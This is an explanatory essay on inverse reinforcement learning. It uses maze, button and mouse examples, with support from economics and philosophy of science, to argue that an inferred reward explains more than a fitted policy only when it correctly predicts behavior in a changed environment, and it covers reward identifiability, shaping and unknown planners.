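# Predicting behavior in changed environments as the test of an inferred reward

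## How does an inferred reward differ from a fitted policy?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating an agent's goals from its behavior. These methods take a record of behavior, such as a taxi driver's routes or a rat's runs through a maze, and produce a reward function, which gives numerical scores to states, actions or outcomes. Researchers model the agent as trying to accumulate this reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds behavior that collects it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested that engineers could use IRL to train machines from skilled demonstrations, and that scientists could use it to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

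For scientific use, a fitted policy is a simpler alternative to an inferred reward. Someone who wants to predict a rat's turns can skip the reward and tabulate how often the rat turns each way at each fork, such as left 88% of the time at one of them. This table is a policy, a map from situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. Fitting a policy directly to behavior, without assuming goals or planning, is called behavioral cloning. A flexible enough policy can often match the recorded behavior as closely as an inferred reward does, so some would say the reward explains the behavior only if it also predicts what happens after the environment changes.

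### Two routes to food

An animal stands at a fork. One corridor reaches food in 3 steps and the other in 5. The food gives the animal a reward of 10, and each step subtracts 1.

The *states* are the places the animal can be: the fork, the spots along each corridor, and the food. The *actions* are the moves it can make in each state, though it has a real choice only at the fork. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows each action, so they include the lengths of the corridors. States, actions, dynamics and outcomes make up the *environment*. The *reward function* assigns −1 to each step and +10 to the food. The *return* is the total reward over a run, which is 10 − 3 = 7 by the short route and 10 − 5 = 5 by the long one.

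The scores don't produce behavior until something turns them into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this a *planner*. They define it as a function that maps a reward to a policy, and they include in it all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias.

The planner in this example is a softmax chooser, which favors the better option without always taking it. It weights each route by e raised to the power of the route's return times a sensitivity β, then divides by the sum of the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1:

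P(short) = e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵) ≈ 0.88

At β = 0 the animal chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to taking the short route every time. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 107 and 105 would give the same 88%.

In symbols, following Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the environment and its reward form a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the reward for doing so, and γ is a discount factor that can shrink later rewards (the example sets it to 1, so nothing shrinks). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over the time steps t, and Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect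 if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The softmax rule then reads

π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b open in s.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule but replaces the sensitivity with its inverse, a temperature, and adds a weight for each action from a reference policy. Other IRL methods apply the softmax to whole routes instead of single actions. The maze has only one real choice, so applying the softmax to actions or to routes gives the same 88%.

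A planner p takes a reward R and dynamics T and returns a policy, π = p(R, T). The policy depends on T, but T no longer appears once the policy is written as a list of probabilities.

### What each method estimates

Behavioral cloning is curve fitting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy (such as a neural network or a linear model) and a measure of error, then adjusting the policy's parameters to minimize that error. A common measure is the log loss, the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded choices. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) also uses it.

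Suppose an observer logs 100 runs and the animal takes the short route on 88 of them. The policy at the fork has one free parameter, q, the probability of taking the short route. Its log loss is −0.88 ln q − 0.12 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.88, so cloning returns the recorded frequency. The observer can fit this policy without knowing how long the corridors were or that there was food at the end of them.

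IRL needs more inputs than fitting a policy does. Arora and Doshi define it as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded trajectories, given an environment that is fully specified except for its reward. Ramachandran and Amir also list the system's dynamics as an input, along with the expert's behavior. Most methods guess a reward, work out the behavior it would produce, compare that with the recorded behavior, adjust the guess, and repeat.

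The observer models the animal as a softmax chooser with sensitivity 1 and an unknown penalty per step, c. The short route saves two steps, so its return is higher by 2c. Setting c = 0.5 implies 73% short choices, which is too few, and c = 2 implies 98%, which is too many. The search stops at c = 1, which implies 88% and fits the observed choices.

The observer can infer only part of the reward from the runs. Both corridors end at the same food, so its value cancels, and the observer would have seen the same 88% if the food had been worth 50. The observer also cannot separate the step cost from the sensitivity, because an animal with half the sensitivity and twice the step cost would make the same choices. The runs therefore give an estimate only of the product of the two, which is enough for what comes next.

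Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. With a cloned policy, the robot might learn that the expert turns right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. With IRL, it might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can apply that preference on new streets.

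### A delay on the short route

Now an experimenter puts a gate in the short corridor that delays the animal for 4 steps, each of which lowers the return by the usual 1. The short route then takes 7 steps and its return drops to 3, while the long route still returns 5.

P(short) = e³ / (e³ + e⁵) ≈ 0.12

| | Short route | Long route | Short choices predicted from reward and softmax | Short choices predicted from fitted policy |
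|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 3 steps, return 7 | 5 steps, return 5 | 88% | 88% |
| Gate on short route | 7 steps, return 3 | 5 steps, return 5 | 12% | 88% |

The reward and the sensitivity are the same in both rows. Only the dynamics change, from T to T′, so the observer gets the new prediction by computing p(R, T′). The fitted policy does not take the dynamics as an input. It stores one number for the fork, so its prediction there is the same under T′ as under T.

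Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, say that a reward transfers more readily than a policy because even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, can make a policy unusable with no straightforward way to revise it. Hao and colleagues build this idea into their formal setup, where a source and a target environment share a reward but have different transition rules. They estimate the reward from behavior in the source, then solve the control problem afresh in the target without copying the source policy.

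The observer could refit the policy after another hundred runs past the gate, and cloning would then reproduce whatever the animal now does, but it could not predict that behavior before those runs. Alternatively, the observer could have recorded the animal under many different delays and fitted a policy that takes the delay as an input. That policy might well predict the animal's behavior at the gate, but it would need those extra records, while the reward model needed records from only one maze.

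### Held-out and cross-environment tests

The usual check on a fitted model is to set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts the part set aside. For IRL, Arora and Doshi describe withholding a few of the demonstrated trajectories. This check is a *held-out test* when the withheld data come from the same environment as the rest.

A held-out test in the original maze cannot distinguish the two models of the two-route animal. Suppose the observer logs 1,000 runs in that maze, fits both models on 800 and tests them on the other 200. Both predict 88%, with an expected log loss of about 0.37. Even a million runs would not help, because the models make the same prediction for every run in that maze.

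A *cross-environment test* asks for predictions in an environment that differs from the one used for fitting, without refitting the reward. Here the reward model predicts that the animal will take the gated route on 12% of runs, and the fitted policy predicts 88%. If the animal takes it on 12% of runs, the reward model's log loss stays at 0.37 while the fitted policy's rises to 1.89. If the animal continues to take it on 88%, the scores are reversed and the test counts against the reward model.

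Held-out tests are still useful because they detect models that have memorized quirks of their training data. In a large environment, they can also distinguish a reward from a crude table of past actions. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on the route preferences of over 25 taxi drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of driving, then had it infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip. A new trip can easily pass through an intersection that is missing from the training data, where a table of past turns has no entry. But a model can do well on all three tasks without being tested on a changed road network, such as one with a closed bridge.

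Toyer and colleagues built their benchmark around this difference. A simulated robot learns to push blocks from ten demonstrations per task, all in one fixed arrangement, and is then tested in new arrangements. A perfect demonstrator would score 1, and a robot that does nothing scores 0. Averaged over the tasks, cloned policies scored 0.64 in the demonstrated arrangement, 0.56 when the experimenters moved the objects slightly, and 0.14 when they fully randomized the positions. On some tasks the robot went through the same motion wherever the objects were. This is good evidence that a policy can succeed in the original setting and still be brittle, but it doesn't show that inferred rewards do better, since the team also tried apprenticeship learning, an IRL method, and could not get it to perform well on most of the tasks.

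Cloned policies have another weakness that is easy to confuse with this one. Small errors can carry a cloned policy into states the demonstrator rarely visited, where it makes larger errors. Gammelli and colleagues discuss this as covariate shift, and it can happen in an unchanged environment. The gate instead makes the policy's number for the fork out of date, even though the fork is the best-documented state in the record.

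An inferred reward can still fail the harder test of predicting behavior in a changed environment. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person just enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. When a shortcut to the goal opens, the same model predicts that the person will continue the boring task, because its reward is wrong. Similarly, in the maze, a reward of 2 for entering the short corridor, with no penalty for steps, fits the 88% perfectly but still predicts 88% after the gate goes in, since it merely encodes the policy. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe transfer across differing dynamics as the aim of IRL, and note that earlier work has shown it is possible when the demonstrations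 come from sufficiently different dynamics. A hundred runs in one maze do not meet that condition. The observer reached 12% by assuming from the outset that every step carries the same penalty.

### Why the reward predicts nothing on its own

The 12% figure also depends on the planner, even if the reward stays the same (−1 per step, +10 for food). An animal that always takes the route with the higher return takes the short route 100% of the time before the gate is added and never afterwards. A softmax chooser with sensitivity 0.5 takes it 73% of the time before and 27% after. An animal that looks only one step ahead expects a reward of −1 in either direction, so it takes each route half the time in both mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward it is given. To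 predict behavior from a reward, an observer must therefore also specify the planner.

The prediction also depends on what the animal believes about the new environment. On its first run after the experimenter installs the gate, the animal has never met a delay, so it plans with the old dynamics, and the same reward and softmax rule give 88%. If it comes to believe that the gate is shut half the time, it expects a delay of 2 steps and a return of 5 by either route, which makes the prediction 50%. The prediction drops to 12% only if the animal knows about the full delay. In a human example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and an observer who assumes that the walker knew this will infer a liking for walks instead of a wish for a drink.

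The informative choices are therefore the ones the animal makes after it has found out about the delay but before it has had much practice at the fork. Before then, it may not know about the gate. After hundreds of gated runs, even an animal with no plan may have learned by trial and error to turn the other way.

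## Why should a reward have to predict behavior in a changed environment?

Runs in the original maze give an observer no reason to choose between the reward model and the fitted policy. The argument for a harder test has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In any one environment, a flexible enough fitted policy predicts behavior at least as well as a reward and planner do.
2. Good prediction in that environment, including on held-out runs, therefore gives no reason to prefer the reward.
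3. A model explains behavior to the extent that it gives correct answers about how the behavior would change if conditions changed.
4. When the dynamics change, a reward and planner yield a new prediction, while the fitted policy yields the old one.
5. So a reward explains more than the fitted policy does only if its new predictions turn out to be right.

The parts of this argument come from economics, machine learning, philosophy and psychology, and the oldest predates IRL by half a century.

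### From economics to machine learning

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo asked why economists should build theories of how people choose when relations with fewer variables often fit the data just as well. He gave the example of someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road and works out a very accurate formula for its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The formula would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it wouldn't explain how the engine works. It could also fail as soon as any working part changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo said such a formula has very little *autonomy*, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch.

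A relation is more autonomous when it holds across a wider range of possible structures, such as those of an economy. Haavelmo called a relation *confluent* if it follows from combining two or more others, and noted that it is never more autonomous than any of them and is usually less so. A policy is confluent. The 88% at the fork follows from the step cost, the softmax rule and the corridor lengths together, so it may no longer hold if any of them changes. The step cost and the softmax rule can still hold when the corridors change.

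Someone who relies on a confluent relation can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In one of Haavelmo's models, banks start raising the interest rate whenever they lend more than they receive in savings, and the excess lending pushes prices up. Prices and interest rates therefore rise together in the record. In this model a rate above the normal level makes prices fall, but someone relying on the record would expect a higher rate to raise them.

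Haavelmo also explained how a good fit can leave out something important. A factor has *potential influence* if changing it would change the outcome, but it has *factual influence* in a set of data only if it varied in that data. In the original maze, corridor length has a large potential influence on the animal's choice but no factual influence, because nobody changed it. An observer can leave it out of the policy and still predict the animal's choices until the gate is added.

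In 1976 Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of the models economists used to forecast the effects of new government policies. The equations in those models summarized people's decision rules under the old policies. People who choose well change their rules when government policy changes, so the fitted coefficients change too. The Phillips curve is a standard example. It is a fitted relation between inflation and unemployment that some economists mistook for a trade-off governments could exploit. Many macroeconomists responded by building models around "deep" parameters of taste and technology, which they expected to stay fixed when government policy changed. Researchers make the same assumption about an inferred reward when they use it to predict behavior in a new environment. A fitted decision rule may fail there for the reason Lucas gave, but a model of tastes won't necessarily do better.

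In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* and made the point about transfer that Arora and Doshi credit to him. Two years later, he and Ng called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). This is plausible for the right reward, but a succinct reward isn't necessarily transferable.

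### Fitting in one design and predicting in another

Premise 1, that a fitted policy can match the reward within one environment, is close to a mathematical truth. The planner turns any reward into a policy. If the observer's class of policies includes that policy, the best-fitting policy in the class has a log loss at least as low on the data used for fitting. With few runs, a flexible policy can still fit noise and predict held-out data worse than the reward does, but this disadvantage shrinks as the data accumulate.

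Work in mathematical psychology supports premise 2, that success within one environment doesn't favor the reward. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) point out in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* that in a large sample, the fitting data and the held-out data converge to the same averages. A held-out test then just repeats the fit, so a flexible model that did best the first time will almost certainly do best again.

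They recommend what they call the *generalization criterion*, which develops a suggestion Mosier made in 1951. A researcher splits the experimental conditions into two designs, estimates each model's parameters in one, and checks that the estimates are precise. After making sure that the models' predictions differ in the other design, the researcher uses the same parameters to predict its results and chooses the model with the smallest error. In the maze, the ungated runs are the first design and the gated runs are the second, where the predictions are 12% and 88%.

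Busemeyer and Wang simulated choices between two risky actions, with 29 payoff conditions and 2,000 choices in each. They fitted three models to the 17 conditions with small or medium payoffs, then used them to predict choices in the 12 conditions with large payoffs. On the first set, a six-parameter model scored best even after a penalty for its extra parameters, with 45 against 177 for a two-parameter model (lower is better). On the large payoffs, the six-parameter model's error was 74,216, compared with 272 for the two-parameter model and 6,420 for a crude one-parameter model.

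The two-parameter model did well because it alone included the principle that people find it harder to tell two options apart when the payoffs are more variable. The simulated choices came from a theory that Busemeyer had helped develop, which includes the same principle. The example therefore shows that the method can pick out a sound model, but not how often it would do so with real behavior.

The method also assumes that the parameters stay the same in both designs. In the maze, each step must still give the animal a reward of −1 after the gate goes in. If the observer had to estimate a new step reward for every maze, inferring a reward would have no advantage over inferring a new policy for every maze.

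### What an explanation has to answer

Premise 3, that explaining behavior requires correct answers about changed conditions, is the philosophical premise of the argument. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalization can explain something only if it is *invariant*, meaning it would still hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. An intervention on X changes X in a way that affects the outcome Y only through X and doesn't coincide with changes in Y's other causes.

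A barometer's needle predicts storms well because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings storms. If someone set the needle at random and nailed it in place each time, its readings would no longer predict storms, so they never explained storms. The ideal gas law, by contrast, gives the new pressure when someone heats a gas in a rigid container, and it would have given a different pressure for a different temperature. Woodward calls such predictions answers to "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

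A critic could reject this standard and hold that a model explains behavior if it shows that the behavior was to be expected. This is roughly the older view that we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the initial conditions. On that view, the 88% policy explains the animal's short choices well enough. Woodward replies with an example from Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr. Jones takes them, so we would expect him not to get pregnant. But the pills don't explain why he doesn't, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

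A fitted policy still has some explanatory value by Woodward's standard, since invariance comes in degrees. The policy relates the animal's location to its next move, so it can correctly predict what would happen if someone moved the animal to a different fork. But it predicts the same move at each location however long the corridors are. The conclusion is therefore only that a successful reward explains more than the policy does.

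Only some changes are informative. Woodward considers the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. That statement would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else, but a penny put in the pocket would not have become a dime. Similarly, repainting the laboratory would probably leave the animal at 88% and would test neither model. A gate that both delayed and frightened the animal would also be a poor test, because the fear could change its choice whatever the penalty for a step.

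Premise 4, that the reward yields a new prediction and the policy doesn't, is true of the reward and policy in the maze but not of all rewards and policies. A reward for entering the short corridor still implies 88%, and a policy fitted to records from many mazes can take corridor length as an input. Haavelmo had allowed for such rules in economics, writing that if every set of conditions leads to exactly one best decision, an economist can "jump over" preferences and go straight from the conditions to the decision.

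### Agents and devices

Even if a policy fits as well as a reward, an observer might prefer the reward because it is simpler. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation. They started from two of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategies for prediction. In the physical stance, an observer predicts what something will do from its makeup and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, an observer treats it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires.

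Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas an observer who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

Orseau and colleagues define a *device* d as a function from past inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output, much like a policy. An *agent* has a utility function u, which plays the role of a reward. It takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer gives each device a prior weight w_d and each utility function a prior weight w_u, with each set of weights adding up to 1. The observer then averages the probabilities that these descriptions give to the recorded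 outputs y, given the inputs x:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over devices

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over utility functions

Here π_u is the agent's policy for u, averaged over values of ε. With even prior odds, the overall mixture is ½M_d + ½M_g, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

Flexibility is a disadvantage in this calculation because a large family of devices must spread its weight over many possible behaviors, which leaves little for the behavior that occurs.

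In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device picks each move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 24 such contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices, but only four possible goals, one per balloon. In a new context, the device mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of ¼. After the same move occurs n times in that context, its probability rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4), so repetitive behavior soon becomes easy to predict.

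The table gives −ln of the probability that each mixture assigned to the triangle's moves. Lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
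| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight trip makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. For the run in which the goal changes, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that can switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent model's figure is 92.14, which is worse than the device model's.

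These results depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. The wall-follower might seem to want to avoid walls, but the agent mixture did not include that goal among its four. The results also depend on the prior. If the observer weights programs by their length and ignores computing time, a device program can contain a whole planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. A prior that also penalizes computing time weakens this limit, but it can make nearly everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty on utility functions to compensate.

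Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a related measure. It is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward at random and solving for a near-optimal policy, divided by the probability of drawing that same policy at random from all policies. They trained a classifier to estimate this ratio in small artificial environments with 10 states and 4 actions. Policies that led to more states and stayed put less often tended to score as more goal-directed. This measure also applies to a policy in a single environment.

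### Systems that would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the device comparison in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviors, its policy is already so short that a goal can't compress it further. The two-route animal is an example, since its policy at the fork and its inferred reward are each a single number. Second, the comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

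Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.30 if it chooses left.

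Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will go left. The probabilities also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm that uses experiments of this kind to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions.

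Under this definition, a system that someone built or trained may, surprisingly, not be an agent on its own. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, though the training process that produced it is.

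The two approaches can therefore give different answers about the same system. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so compression gives a strong case for a goal. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would presumably keep playing for more, so Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent. The mouse's single choice leaves little to compress, but the mouse adapts, so its results are the reverse of the network's.

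Adaptation is still less than the argument's conclusion requires. If the two-route animal dropped from 88% to 60% short choices after the gate went in, it would have adapted, but the reward model's prediction of 12% would be badly wrong. Kenton and colleagues also let the mouse learn about a change over repeated trials, and they measure its behavior after the learning has settled. A mouse that adjusts by trial and error alone would pass, even if it never worked out the consequences of its choices in advance.

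### Objections to the argument

The calculation by Orseau and colleagues supports the objection that simplicity can be enough without transfer. Suppose a maze has 50 forks, and the corridors at each fork have different lengths. If one step cost fits all 50 choice frequencies, the reward replaces 50 numbers with one, which seems to deserve some credit. An observer could also estimate the step cost from 25 forks and use it to predict choices at the other 25. Busemeyer and Wang mention a variant of their method that splits conditions at random in this way, although they expect a carefully chosen new design to be more informative.

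So premise 2 is too strong for large environments, where variation from place to place can partly substitute for an experiment, though less reliably. For example, long corridors might also be darker, and the animal might be avoiding the dark. An experimenter can rule this out by lengthening a corridor without changing the light. Haavelmo warned that simplicity can also mislead. He thought economists' greatest difficulty was often that their data looked simpler than they expected from theory, which tempted them to discard the parts of the theory that could have explained later breaks in the pattern.

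Another objection is that a model can predict correctly without identifying the mechanism. The two-parameter model did well on large payoffs even though it treated twice the money as worth twice as much, which the process behind the simulated choices did not. In the maze, even the gated runs can't separate the step cost from the sensitivity. This is a good reason not to conclude that the animal's brain stores a cost of 1 per step. The argument doesn't require that conclusion, because it treats success in a changed environment only as necessary for a better explanation. An observer who wants to narrow down the mechanism can also test predictions of other measurements. Busemeyer and Townsend, for instance, fitted choice models to people's choices and then used the estimated parameters to predict response times.

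A harder problem for premise 3 is how to choose the level of explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account doesn't sufficiently restrict which variables an explanation may use, so it either fails to favor abstract explanations over detailed ones or favors explanations that are too abstract. A complete account of the animal's neurons would presumably also predict what it does at the gate, along with much else. The argument for preferring a successful reward to a fitted policy therefore gives no reason to prefer the reward to the neural account.

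A reward may also be useful as a summary of behavior in one setting. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) aim to describe imperfect decision makers with a few interpretable parameters, such as how flexible their decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs are. A hospital could learn something by using such parameters to compare how its doctors order tests, even if the numbers would not hold at any other hospital.

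This is a fair defense of such models as descriptions. But Jarrett and colleagues see description as a first step toward improving decisions, for example through medical guidelines. A new guideline changes the conditions under which doctors choose. If the hospital uses the fitted parameters to forecast how its doctors will respond, those parameters must also hold under the new conditions.

Dennett's view suggests a more basic challenge, that predictive success is enough to attribute a goal. As Xu and Rivera summarize it, there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well that description models it. Someone who accepts this has little reason to worry about a hidden mechanism behind a successful reward, but still has to decide which predictions matter. In the original maze, an observer can use either the goal or the table, much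 as with the thermostat. The choice matters only for changes such as the gate, so an observer who only needs predictions for the ungated maze can keep the table.

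## When does behavior in one environment fix what a reward predicts in another?

An agent faces two buttons. Pressing L leads to outcome X, pressing R leads to outcome Y, and the agent presses L. One reward that fits this behavior gives 1 for reaching X. Another gives 1 for pressing L, whatever the outcome. Both rewards predict the same presses in this environment, so watching the agent there for longer can't distinguish them.

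Then an experimenter swaps the outcomes, so L leads to Y and R leads to X. The reward for X now predicts pressing R, while the reward for pressing L still predicts pressing L.

| What happens | Reward for X | Reward for pressing L | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then X | 1 | 1 | Before the swap |
| R, then Y | 0 | 0 | Before the swap |
| L, then Y | 0 | 1 | After the swap |
| R, then X | 1 | 0 | After the swap |

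*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an expert demonstrates how to bake a cake in a particular kitchen. Any reward that leads to the right behavior is good enough there, but a different kitchen may offer new options on which the candidate rewards differ.

*Identifiability* is the extent to which the data determine a single reward. The two-button example shows that even unlimited data can fail to do this.

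### A policy in disguise

The reward for pressing L is just the agent's policy rewritten as a reward, like the reward for entering the short corridor in the two-route maze. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe that works for any deterministic policy π:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, recovers π from R_π. So does a planner that looks far ahead, because following π collects 1 at every step and no other behavior can collect more, whatever the dynamics. R_π therefore predicts the old policy in every environment with the same states and actions, as the fitted policy does.

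To predict R after the swap, the observer needs some reason to exclude this reward.

### How a reward can absorb the old dynamics

Other rewards have the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose that being in X gives a reward of 1, one step after the press, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The return for pressing L is then 0.9.

*Potential shaping* changes a reward by adding terms that cancel out over a whole run. The observer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The new reward, as Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is

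R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's discounted potential on arriving there and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a long run from a state s₀, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This shifts the return of every run from s₀ by the same amount, so the shaping never changes which behavior is best.

Let X have a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering X now gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Leaving X adds −1, which cancels the original reward for being there. The reward has moved from the outcome to the step before it, and the return for pressing L is still 0.9.

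This does no harm as long as the reward is for *entering X*, because the payment will follow X to the other button. But many IRL methods write the reward as a function of the state and action alone. The observer then has to fill in the next state from the dynamics:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with the sum running over next states s′.

T stands for the old dynamics, in which L led to X. L therefore gets 0.9 and R gets 0, so r′ rewards pressing L. The observer started with a reward for reaching X and ended with one for pressing L, and the agent's behavior before the swap could not have distinguished the two.

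A shaped reward can also mispredict behavior when the discount factor changes. Suppose that pressing R gives a reward of 0.6 immediately. With γ = 0.9, pressing L is worth 0.9 under both the original reward and the shaped one, so the agent presses L. If γ falls to 0.5, pressing L is worth only 0.5 under the original reward, so the agent switches to R. The shaped reward still gives 0.9 for L immediately, so it predicts that the agent will keep pressing L.

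Skalse and Abate prove that even if the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under arbitrary new dynamics or an arbitrary new discount factor. This holds for three common planners: perfect optimization, the softmax rule, and a planner that trades reward against a bonus for keeping its choices random.

By contrast, they find that transfer to new starting states is trivial to guarantee. But this gives the reward no advantage over a fitted policy, which already covers every state in their setting.

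The negative result applies only when a reward must yield *exactly* the right optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate expect the errors to be small when the new dynamics are close to the old ones. The result may also not hold if the observer considers only some kinds of reward. For example, they note that if a reward function can give reward for only a single transition, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

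The equal step penalty in the two-route maze was a restriction of this kind. An observer of the two buttons who considers only rewards for outcomes makes a similar restriction, and will predict R after the swap. That restriction may well be reasonable, but the agent's presses before the swap are no evidence for it.

### Unknown planners

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behavior can't identify the planner either, even across many environments. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward as its negative, so pairing −p with −R gives the same policy as pairing p with R. No change to the dynamics can therefore distinguish an agent that likes X and picks the best option from one that hates X and always picks the worst. Both will press L before the swap and R after it.

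Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the behavior favors the wrong combinations. The shortest computer program that produces a fitting planner and reward can be extended with a few instructions that run the planner on the reward and output the policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into R_π with a greedy planner. This combination, which only encodes the policy, is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one that fits.

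A realistic account of a person would probably be much more complex. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of each such bias.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a person values, but less so for someone who only wants to predict behavior. The agent that likes X and the perverse agent that hates it behave identically everywhere, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. The greedy planner with a reward for pressing L makes a different prediction, which would be refuted if the agent pressed R after the swap. The observer has to fix both the planner and the reward before the test, because switching planners afterwards could always keep the reward consistent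 with the result.

The planner doesn't have to be exactly right, though. Suppose the observer assumes a softmax rule, but the agent uses a different rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen and the best actions the highest chance. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies in the environment where the observer fitted it. They find no such tolerance for error when the observer assumes perfect optimization.

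### What a second environment adds

An observer can reduce the ambiguity from shaping by watching the agent under different dynamics. Suppose the agent at the two buttons is a softmax chooser with a sensitivity of 1. Let ℓ be the extra reward for pressing L instead of R, and x the extra reward for getting X instead of Y, ignoring discounting. The log odds of pressing L, ln(P(L)/P(R)), are then

ℓ + x before the swap, and ℓ − x after it.

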